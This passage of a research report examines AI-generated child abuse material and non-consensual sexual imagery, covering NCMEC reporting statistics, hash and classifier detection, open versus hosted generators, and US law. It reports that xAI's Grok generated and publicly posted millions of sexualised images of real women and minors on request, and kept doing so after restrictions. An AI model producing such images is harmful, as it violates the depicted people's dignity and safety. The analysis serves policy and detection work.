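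In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn put part of the blame on the reporting form, which had a single box for "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for a newly generated picture, a written request for one, an attempt to upload a known abuse image to an AI service, or a known image in a training set. Unless the company added an explanation, these reports looked the same. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form, but that companies would still decide what to disclose. Amazon, for example, had included neither the file nor its hash in its reports.

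A later human review found that nearly all of Amazon's apparent matches to known abuse images were false alarms. According to Amazon's annual report on CSAM, 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports from training data concerned real CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

Amazon had deliberately used what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" for matches. This was a reasonable way to clean a training set, because losing a million harmless files out of billions mattered little, while a missed abuse image could have ended up in a model. But reporting every match without checking it first made much less sense. Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). McNulty explained in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that nobody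 could act on the reports because Amazon did not disclose where it had found the files. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false alarms only a week before Bloomberg's story.

Amazon has since changed its detection system and now gives NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that the company's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

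The 2024 total of 67,000 may have a similar problem. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the AI box on all of them, they made up nearly half of the total.

### The other 400,000 reports

An earlier version of NCMEC's page on generative AI gave the total of 1.5 million and explained Amazon's part in it. The current version gives only the lower total and does not mention the change, though Amazon's retraction is the likely reason. It divides the remaining reports as follows:

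| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a written prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
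| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 200,000 |

So NCMEC does not know what AI had to do with about half of the cases. In March it put the number of such cases at 133,000, but its categories at that time added up to only about 330,000.

NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 reports involved people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That figure is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows, and the fourth makes up four-fifths of it. The fourth row's description is vague enough to include someone who gave an existing abuse picture to an AI tool and got nothing back. Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern people who had made or kept generated material.

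However, the number of reports doesn't show how many generated images there were, since one report can contain many files. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000 as AI-generated. Companies therefore failed to label most of the AI-generated files, and they also ticked the AI box for a great deal of material that AI had not made.

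These totals are uncertain, but NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators have identified as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM from 2024 and 2025. Many of the offenders were people in the children's lives.

### The 8,400% rise

In November 2026 The Guardian and other outlets reported that AI-generated abuse material had risen by 8,400% in two years. The figure comes from Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), the work of a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, which gives it more exactly as 8,411%. NCMEC's figures for 2023 and 2025 produce the same result:

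(400,000 − 4,700) / 4,700 ≈ 84.11, or 8,411%

The calculation therefore leaves out Amazon's false alarms. With them, the rise would have been about 31,800%.

Childlight's website labels the figure a rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". The term "AI-generated" is wrong because NCMEC counts any link to AI, including old photographs in a training set and, as Kamachee and colleagues note, guides to grooming. "Globally" is partly fair, since 77% of the American CyberTipline's reports in 2025 concerned uploads by users in other countries.

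The starting point is also very low. NCMEC began counting these reports in January 2023 but did not give companies a way to mark files as AI-generated until October. Some of the later growth must come from companies learning to use that option. Reports rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2025, when the option was available throughout.

Childlight itself warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). It wants separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. Nobody can calculate from the published figures how much reports of generated images have grown since 2023, because NCMEC has not used such categories throughout that period.

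### Exact and perceptual hashes

A program calculates an exact hash, such as SHA-256, from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost certainly have different ones. If someone resizes a picture or saves it again, its bytes change and the hash changes completely, even if the picture looks the same.

Perceptual hashes solve this problem by describing how a picture looks. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the best known. It converts a picture to shades of grey, resizes it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each part. The result is a list of numbers, and two pictures match if their lists are close enough.

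Meta published a free alternative, PDQ, in 2019. It works in four steps:

1. The program converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It rewrites the small picture as a mixture of wave patterns, some of which describe broad areas of light and dark and others fine detail.
3. It keeps 256 of the broader patterns and finds the median of their values.
4. It writes a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

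This gives every picture a code of 256 bits. Resizing or compressing the picture mostly affects fine detail, so only a few bits change. To compare pictures a and b, the program counts the positions at which their codes differ:

d = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The usual rule is that the pictures match if d is 31 or less. A resized copy might differ from the original in 10 bits, for example, and would match.

For two unrelated pictures, each bit has a roughly even chance of differing. The average distance is therefore 256 × ½ = 128, and the standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is 97 bits below the average, or about 12 standard deviations. If the bits were independent, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Real pictures have more in common than that, especially simple ones with plain backgrounds, so false matches do occur.

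A newly generated picture is unrelated, in this sense, to every picture on the list. Its hash would differ from a typical entry in about 128 bits, and even the closest of 12 million entries would probably differ in more than 80. The scan would miss the picture, however obviously illegal it was. Accepting looser matches would not help, because the picture's hash is no closer to those of the abuse images on the list than a holiday photograph's is.

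But a looser standard produces false alarms. Comparing 5 billion pictures with 12 million hashes takes 60 quadrillion comparisons. The coin-toss model predicts no chance matches among them with a limit of 31 bits, but about 800,000 with a limit of 75, which is still far below the average distance. Amazon's annual report doesn't give the threshold or the type of hash it used for training data, so this example only illustrates how a very large scan can produce a million false matches.

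### What hash matching can still find

Much of the abuse material online is old. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and fewer than half were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Hash matching identifies these copies automatically, so analysts can skip them and spend their time on new pictures, which may show a child who is still being abused.

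Hash matching also works on training data, because a dataset from the web consists of existing pictures. Thiel used it to find abuse images in LAION-5B, and Amazon used it to find its 4,376 files. Removing such images keeps known victims' pictures out of a model, even if the model can still combine other subjects into something illegal.

A generated image becomes as easy to recognise as a photograph once someone has found it and added its hash to a list. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they share its hash with companies. NCMEC's list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. Companies are not required to use the list, and only 78 did, while more than 2,000 are registered to report to the CyberTipline.

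Someone who appears in a picture can also start the process. NCMEC's Take It Down service creates hashes of sexual images of people under 18, including AI-generated ones, and gives them to participating platforms. In 2025 people used it to request the removal of more than 273,000 images and videos. If classmates are passing around a fake nude of a teenager, the service could limit how far the picture spreads. But it can't help with pictures the teenager doesn't know about, or with new ones, which the same app can make in seconds with different hashes.

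When a model-hosting platform deletes an add-on that produces CSAM or sexual images of a real person, it can keep an exact hash of the file and reject identical copies, even under a new title. This takes almost no effort and would stop the simplest attempts to re-upload the add-on.

A model file contains numbers and, unlike an image, has no fixed appearance for a hash to capture. Many slightly different sets of numbers produce nearly the same pictures. If a program saves an add-on in another format or rounds its numbers, every parameter may change slightly, and the exact hash changes completely. Training the add-on a little further or merging it into a checkpoint has the same effect. People do all these things for ordinary reasons, such as saving disk space, so copies with new hashes appear even when nobody is trying to avoid detection.

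A perceptual hash for models would have to recognise files that behave alike. The screening methods that Suriyakumar and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute published in 2026 come closer to this because they are based on how an add-on changes its base model, not on the file's exact bytes. But they are classifiers, so they make a different kind of mistake from hash matching.

### OpenAI's classifier for unseen images

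Hash matching can only find images that are already on a list, whereas a classifier estimates whether a new image is CSAM from patterns it learned in training. Platforms have relied on a handful of such classifiers for years, knowing little about how well they worked. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new one. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes a model's training data, performance and weaknesses.

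According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, OpenAI is the only developer to publish a model card for a child safety classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on data from past cases, under restricted access and in partnership with NCMEC. The classifier also estimates whether a suspected abuse image is AI-generated, which could help companies add the labels they often leave out.

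OpenAI tested its new classifier on pictures that users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 200, and the share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would have fewer images to look at, but the test doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

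Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, and each measured something different:

- fal, which runs image and video models for developers, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- invideo AI, a video service, said that one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

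The first two figures measure how often a flag was right or had consequences, while the third measures how much of the material the classifier found. A classifier can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

The card's most worrying result is that the main signal missed about 38.7% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups. The signal was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child, at least in the test data.

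Rodriguez and colleagues think OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these figures and should now find the cause of the unevenness. The test data may not reflect the material platforms receive, and American racial categories are a poor measure of appearance. Competing classifiers may be as uneven or worse, but their developers have not published the figures. The card also describes limits that OpenAI can't remove alone, including the lack of common standards and the difficulty of handling such sensitive data. A classifier trained on another source, such as the British police's image database, would probably make different mistakes.

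### Rare images and false alarms

As with screening add-ons, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when illegal pictures are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, 100 of them illegal, and uses a classifier that finds 95% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 illegal pictures and about 1,000 legal ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct.

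In general, if p is the share of pictures that are illegal, s the share of those that the classifier finds, and f the share of legal pictures that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The same classifier looks much better on a platform with more illegal pictures:

| Illegal pictures per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
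|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

For this reason, fal's 72% may not hold elsewhere. A family photo service could use the same classifier with the same settings and find that most of its flags were pictures of children in the bath.

Amazon's scan is a real example of the problem, although it used hashes rather than a classifier. If "billions" of files meant only two billion, its 1,093,671 false alarms were about 0.05% of the files, half the rate of the hypothetical classifier. Yet only one report in 251 was correct, because so few of the files were CSAM.

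A platform can reduce false alarms by flagging only the pictures with the highest scores, but it will then miss more abuse. It can also have people check the flags before anyone faces a ban or a police inquiry. OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations that can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, has added the classifier to its moderation tool, Coop, alongside perceptual hash matching. Hash matching can identify known images, so the classifier and the reviewers need to examine only new ones.

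Checking takes time and exposes reviewers to disturbing pictures. A large company can handle this more easily than a small site that hosts add-ons.

### Pictures that nobody uploads

Every method described so far requires a company to have the image, so none covers images that someone generates at home with an open-weight model and keeps there. The CyberTipline's figures also omit these images unless the person later uploads them or someone else finds and reports them.

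By contrast, a company that hosts its models, such as OpenAI, can see what users request and upload. OpenAI reports what it finds, and it sent NCMEC about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, second only to Amazon. This doesn't mean that its models are especially good at making CSAM. OpenAI can also intervene with warnings, introduced along with the classifier, that interrupt users looking for abuse material, offer help and suspend access to ChatGPT for 24 hours.

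The CyberTipline's figures are therefore poor evidence about open models in either direction. Kamachee and colleagues cite the rise from 4,700 reports to 67,000 as part of a surge that followed Stable Diffusion's release. There probably was a surge, as the IWF's findings suggest, but the reports can't show how much of it came from open models. Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. If offenders moved from a well-monitored service to a model on their own computers, reports would fall even if they made more images.

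## Wan and Grok: an open and a closed generator compared

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its video generator, Grok Imagine, on its own computers but deliberately allowed it to make sexual content. In the last days of 2025, users of its chatbot Grok then began making sexualised pictures of real people on a scale that experts on online harassment called unique. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight video model that many people use to make sexual videos on their own computers. If abuse depended mainly on open weights, Grok should have produced far less of it than Wan.

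### Ten open video models

Kamachee and colleagues looked for open video models that people use for sexual content more than their general popularity would predict. They started with the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 8, 2025, which gave them ten model families. They then searched for each model's name on six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, and in the model listings of Civitai and an archive of removed Civitai models. They also counted videos on Civitai.

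For each model, they compared its share of the sexual results with its share of the ordinary ones. Wan had 62% of the sexual model listings and 41% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 1.5. Five of the ten models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Model listings (sexual / ordinary) | Reddit results (sexual / ordinary) | What the developer published about sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 62% / 41% | 40% / 16% | One sentence on filtering the training data |
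| Stable Video Diffusion | 8% / 9% | 46% / 24% | Two licence sections prohibiting NCII |
| HunyuanVideo | 16% / 24% | 6% / 9% | One licence clause prohibiting NCII |
| LTX-Video | 6% / 3% | 0.5% / 11% | Nothing |
| Mochi 1 | 0.7% / 14% | 0.2% / 4% | Nothing |

Wan was the only model with a ratio above 1 in all three searches. But the gap almost disappeared among videos on Civitai, where Wan generated 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others. People there most likely used Wan for both because it worked best. The gap in the listings suggests that people who adapt models for sexual content favoured Wan somewhat more than others did, but that preference is too small to explain Wan's success.

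Counting search results is a crude method. Mochi is also a rice cake and a popular name for pets, and a search for "Wan" may find Obi-Wan Kenobi. Most of these accidental matches would count as ordinary results. The archive copies models from Civitai, so some listings may be counted twice. Stable Video Diffusion came out more than a year before Wan, so Reddit users have had longer to write about it.

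Developers' disclosures had no clear connection with how people used their models. Stable Video Diffusion's licence contained the most language against NCII, yet it was the model mentioned most often on the sexual forums. Mochi's developer published nothing about NCII, and hardly anyone seems to have used Mochi to make sexual content.

Wan casts doubt on the idea that data filtering keeps sexual use low, as it seemed to do for Stable Diffusion 2. Alibaba did not give the cut-off for its filter, so the filter may have been weak. Or it may have worked but made little difference, because users can add what is missing with a LoRA or have Wan animate a picture they supply. Wan was also good enough at making videos that people had a reason to adapt it, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 had to compete with an unfiltered version 1.

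Kamachee and colleagues also searched Reddit for Grok Imagine in November 2025, before the scandal. They found 0.58 results on the sexual forums for every result on the ordinary ones, compared with 1.39 for Wan. The average for the ten open models, calculated from their figures, was about 0.55. Grok Imagine was therefore about as prominent on the sexual forums as we would expect from its general popularity, although it was one of the few leading closed generators that allowed sexual videos.

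### What people posted on one 4chan board

Search results show which models people talk about. To find out which ones they use, Cui and colleagues examined 49,874 images and videos posted on a 4chan board between January 27 and March 8, 2026. They identified AI-made sexual images of real people in four steps:

1. A classifier discarded images that were not sexual.
2. Hive, a commercial detector, judged whether each remaining image was AI-generated. This produced 13,539 images.
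3. A second detector looked for real photographs in which AI had changed only the clothing. It found 2,363 that Hive had passed as real.
4. The researchers watched 200 of the videos, found that more than 98% were AI-generated and sexual, and counted all 8,203.

These add up to the study's 24,105 items. Overall, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. The share was higher for videos (60.3%) than for images (53.5%).

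None of the four steps checks that the person shown is real. A picture of an invented woman would pass the first two and then count as a non-celebrity, which would inflate the 55.8%. Such pictures are probably uncommon, because people on the board mostly ask for images of someone they name or show. The detector for altered photographs made no mistakes on its 42 test pictures, but with so few pictures its true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

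The researchers also used Hive to identify the model behind each item. Hive returns a ranked list of possible models with a confidence score for each, and the researchers accepted the top result. For each video, they ran Hive on five frames and took a majority vote. This method attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to the next model, Tencent's HunyuanVideo.

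Cui and colleagues do not report testing these attributions on files whose origin they knew. A detector can only identify models it has been trained to recognise, so it may attribute the output of a new or heavily adapted model to an older, related one. Compressing and reposting a file can also weaken the traces the detector relies on. Cui and colleagues did not attribute the altered photographs to any model, because detectors often mistake such images for real photographs.

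The rankings are more reliable than the exact percentages. Among the 4,216 adapted models that users of the board linked to, the most common base models were Stable Diffusion XL (36%) and Flux (30%), the same order as in Hive's results. Wan's lead among videos is so large that another model could come first only if Hive had misidentified a great many of them.

The type of target also affected which image model people used. Stable Diffusion XL made 36.4% of the images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of non-celebrities, probably because people have published so many LoRAs of celebrities for it. Wan made 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of non-celebrities. It needs only one photograph to start from, so the supply of LoRAs matters less.

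### Grok's eleven days

Grok has an account on X, the social network xAI owns. Users can ask it a question or request a picture in a public reply, and it answers in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI added a feature that let users alter a photograph by describing the change. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. It made more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

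The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk had unsuccessfully sued over earlier research on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made between December 29 and January 8 and labelled them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. CCDH classed 12,995 images as sexualised and scaled this up to Grok's total of about 4.6 million:

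(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images overall. The estimate of 3 million has a sampling error of about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for labelling mistakes, such as wrong guesses about age.

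CCDH's definition of a sexualized image affects the total much more than sampling does. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine consent. The 3 million therefore includes images of people who asked for a picture of themselves in a bikini, as Musk did, and is not a count of NCII.

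In another study, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked some of the results by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. Women made up 81% of those people. The three studies used different definitions, but all imply well over a million such images in less than two weeks.

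### Restrictions and investigations

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell substantially. About a week later, X announced that the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

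X was also slow to remove the images Grok had posted. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image at its own web address.

AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations and that several countries blocked Grok. The European Commission opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. People whose pictures Grok had altered also sued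 xAI.

The restrictions did not end the abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image between February 19 and March 27, after both changes. A language model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had made one. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%.

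CCDH's 65% and the later study's 3% cannot be compared to show the effect of the restrictions, because CCDH counted any picture with revealing clothing, while the later study required an explicit request. The researchers have no comparable figures from before January and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. They also left out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available. X may have removed some of those images because they were abusive. If all the missing images were abusive, the true share would be 5.8%.

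### Nudification services

People who can't run Wan and won't ask Grok in public can use a nudification service, which needs only a photograph. A study of 20 such sites, cited by Cui and colleagues, found prices starting at $0.06 an image. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. They also cite a 2025 audit of 85 sites by the news outlet Indicator, which put the trade's annual revenue at over $36 million.

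In a January 2026 count, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found much larger figures. It identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. Together, they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Some of these apps probably have other uses, so the totals don't measure how often people used them to undress women. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

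These services and the open models seem to serve different people. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compared 4chan with six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. 4chan users shared technical advice and files, including 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. Reddit users mostly promoted services, linking to 54 of them. The adapted model that 4chan users mentioned most for making such images came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

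Nobody outside the trade knows which models most of these services run. Ding and colleagues report that the sites advertise their use of AI without naming the model, and they found no study that traces the sites to particular models. Kamachee and colleagues say that the tools built around open models have enabled dozens of such services. This is plausible because an operator who rents a server and installs an open model needs no one's permission and faces no filter. But DeepNude offered the same service in 2019, before Stable Diffusion existed. Journalists have also got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women in photographs into bikinis, so some services may use a closed model without the knowledge of the company that runs it.

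Cui and colleagues' results cannot show which models these services use, because their attributions exclude altered photographs, which are what the services sell. Victims who sue a service might be able to make its operator name the model in court. Until the models are known, the services' revenue and visitor figures are not evidence about open models.

### How the two routes differ

Grok was far easier to use than Wan. Making and publishing a fake nude used to involve finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture and posting it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* points out that a single public reply on X did all of this. Wan requires a powerful graphics card, some software and patience, although one guide shared on the 4chan board explains how to cut the time for a clip from 50 minutes to five. Many people on that board evidently could not manage it themselves.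 They posted 16,876 requests for others to fulfil, and Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of these to a response. The share answered is probably higher, because the face-matching software they used would have missed unclear faces.

Experienced users also help others learn. Medeiros and colleagues linked users who answer questions and write guides to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer to the 4chan community began making images. Some of those newcomers might have learned anyway, but the finding suggests the skill barrier is lower for people who join such a community.

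CCDH estimates that Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images a day, while users of the 4chan board posted fewer than 600. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because CCDH sampled everything Grok posted publicly, whereas nobody can count the images people make at home with Wan and keep or share privately. CCDH's total also includes swimwear, while the 4chan material was sexually explicit.

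A hosted service also keeps records of who asked for what. The 1,526 confirmed cases from February and March came from 839 X accounts, and nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of them. X could have suspended those nine quickly. On 4chan, 91% of posts were anonymous, and although a detector may identify a video as Wan's output, it can't identify who ran the model. Nudification services fall between the two. Indicator's audit found that 53 of the 85 sites let customers sign in with a Google account, so records exist, but investigators need someone to hand them over.

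Outsiders can't see those records unless the company allows it. X refused to give the *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* researchers data they had requested under the Digital Services Act. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, into non-consensual images on the site. He adds that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, quoting a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

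Wan and Grok differ most clearly in what can be done once someone notices the harm. xAI could reduce Grok's output within days, and governments and Apple knew whom to pressure. Alibaba cannot change the copies of Wan that people have already downloaded. But xAI could have acted much sooner. In May 2025, seven months before the flood began, 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures on X. Open weights therefore affect whether anyone can stop the abuse much more than they affect how fast it can grow.

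Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because Grok also had a huge audience and was free at first. A fairer test would compare how much people use the same model for sexual imagery when they download it and when they use it through a filtered service, but nobody has published such a study.

### Does one unsafe model make safeguards pointless?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a developer gains nothing by making a new open model safe once an unsafe one is available. People who make this argument say that anyone who wants sexual images will use the unsafe model, so the safeguards only inconvenience everyone else.

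Their first reply, which they illustrate with online piracy, is that obstacles reduce abuse even if determined people get around them. Safeguards also prevent accidental sexual images, keep abusive tools from seeming normal, and make it easier to legally punish someone who deliberately removes one. X's change on January 8 offers some support for the first reply, since requiring payment was a small obstacle and the number of images still fell sharply. But paying also links a request to a person's bank card, and fear of exposure may have deterred people more than the price.

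Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices last because people build tools and habits around the first good model, so a safe one could influence what comes later. The history of image models supports the claim that early choices last, but only partly supports the conclusion about safe models. Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and 2023 still accounted for more than two-fifths of the generated images on the 4chan board in 2026. Someone who thinks safeguards are pointless would expect the same result.

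Video models have changed faster. Stable Video Diffusion was the leading video model on the sexual Reddit forums in autumn 2025, but a few months later Wan generated most of the videos on 4chan. If people keep moving to better models, safeguards in the next one could matter, because anyone who stays with an older, unsafe model gets worse results. Those safeguards matter less as older models become good enough, and for still images they may already be.

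The most direct evidence against optimism comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They studied what happened on three other sites after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later. One was the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues later examined. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined other pornographic sections of each site, choosing weights so that the mixture matched the deepfake section's activity before the events. The estimated effect in week t is then

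effect = Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

where Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section, Yⱼₜ the number in another section j, and wⱼ that section's weight.

Activity rose on all three sites. The 4chan board had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected, a second site had 737 more, and the AI section of the third had 103 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

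The finding is good evidence that demand persisted, but weaker evidence that the two events caused the rise. On the second site, the increase began in March, before either event. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its figures around that time hard to interpret. More importantly, comparing deepfakes with other pornography cannot separate the effects of a new law from those of better AI tools, which would also raise activity mainly in the deepfake sections. Alibaba had released one such tool, Wan, that February.

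The study also provides little evidence about safeguards in models. Closing a website leaves its users with the same tools and skills, so they only need a new place to post, whereas a safeguard in a model makes the images harder to produce. The safeguard's effect depends on how good the alternatives are.

The "already released" argument also has a weakness that doesn't depend on these figures. Any developer can use it to justify releasing a model without safeguards, and each such release makes it more persuasive for the next developer. Kamachee and colleagues call it a pretext for a race to the bottom. They suggest that developers with enough resources first offer a new model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it and fix what they can before publishing the weights. None of the ten video developers reported doing this. The first nine days of January's flood on X show how quickly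 a hosted service can reveal a problem, though a trial would need far fewer users and an operator willing to stop it.

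## The Anderegg case and the laws aimed at image generators

In May 2024 a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, over obscene images of children that he had allegedly generated at home with Stable Diffusion. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that the government could not punish him for keeping such images at home, because they showed no real child. The ruling limits what the American government can do about such images when people make them with open models and never share them. Some newer laws instead apply to image generators or the companies that supply them.

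### The charges

In the US Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), prosecutors allege that Anderegg ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop with add-ons that other users had made for drawing genitalia. Investigators found more than 13,000 generated images on it, at least hundreds of which allegedly sexualised young children. People also make such add-ons for lawful pornography, so the creators of the ones he used may not have intended this use.

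Anderegg allegedly told a 15-year-old boy on Instagram how he made his images and sent him some of them. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the messages to the CyberTipline. Prosecutors said the police caught him only because of this report. They also said that AI companies' promises about future models would do little to stop skilled offenders from running older versions at home.

The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) lists four counts:

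| Count | Alleged conduct | After the August 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene images of minors, October to December 2023 | Stands |
| 2 | Distributing such an image, October 7, 2023 | Stands |
| 3 | Sending obscene material to someone under 16, October 7, 2023 | Stands |
| 4 | Possessing such an image, October 2023 to February 2024 | Dismissed |

Counts 1, 2 and 4 rely on a 2003 law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist, while federal child pornography law covers only material involving actual, identifiable minors. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, had predicted that prosecutors would turn to the little-used 2003 law because it does not require them to prove that a realistic picture shows a real child. Kinsley (2026), in *The Myth Revisited*, finds that federal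 prosecutions of adult pornographers have nearly disappeared since 2015 and that the government now uses obscenity charges mainly alongside child pornography charges.

### Four Supreme Court rulings

American courts treat obscenity and child pornography as separate categories, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers neither. A work is obscene if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

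In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film in his home. It held that states could still ban the sale of such films but had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch.

The Court treated images of real children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) it allowed states to ban the sale of child pornography whether or not it was obscene, because making it requires abusing a child and circulating it adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession at home as well. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control what Osborne thought.

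Congress then banned computer-generated images that appeared to show minors, even if the images were not obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down that ban because the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on a real child having been abused to make the picture. Congress responded with the 2003 law, which covers an image of an invented child only if the image is obscene.

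Together with the Anderegg ruling, these decisions produce the following rules:

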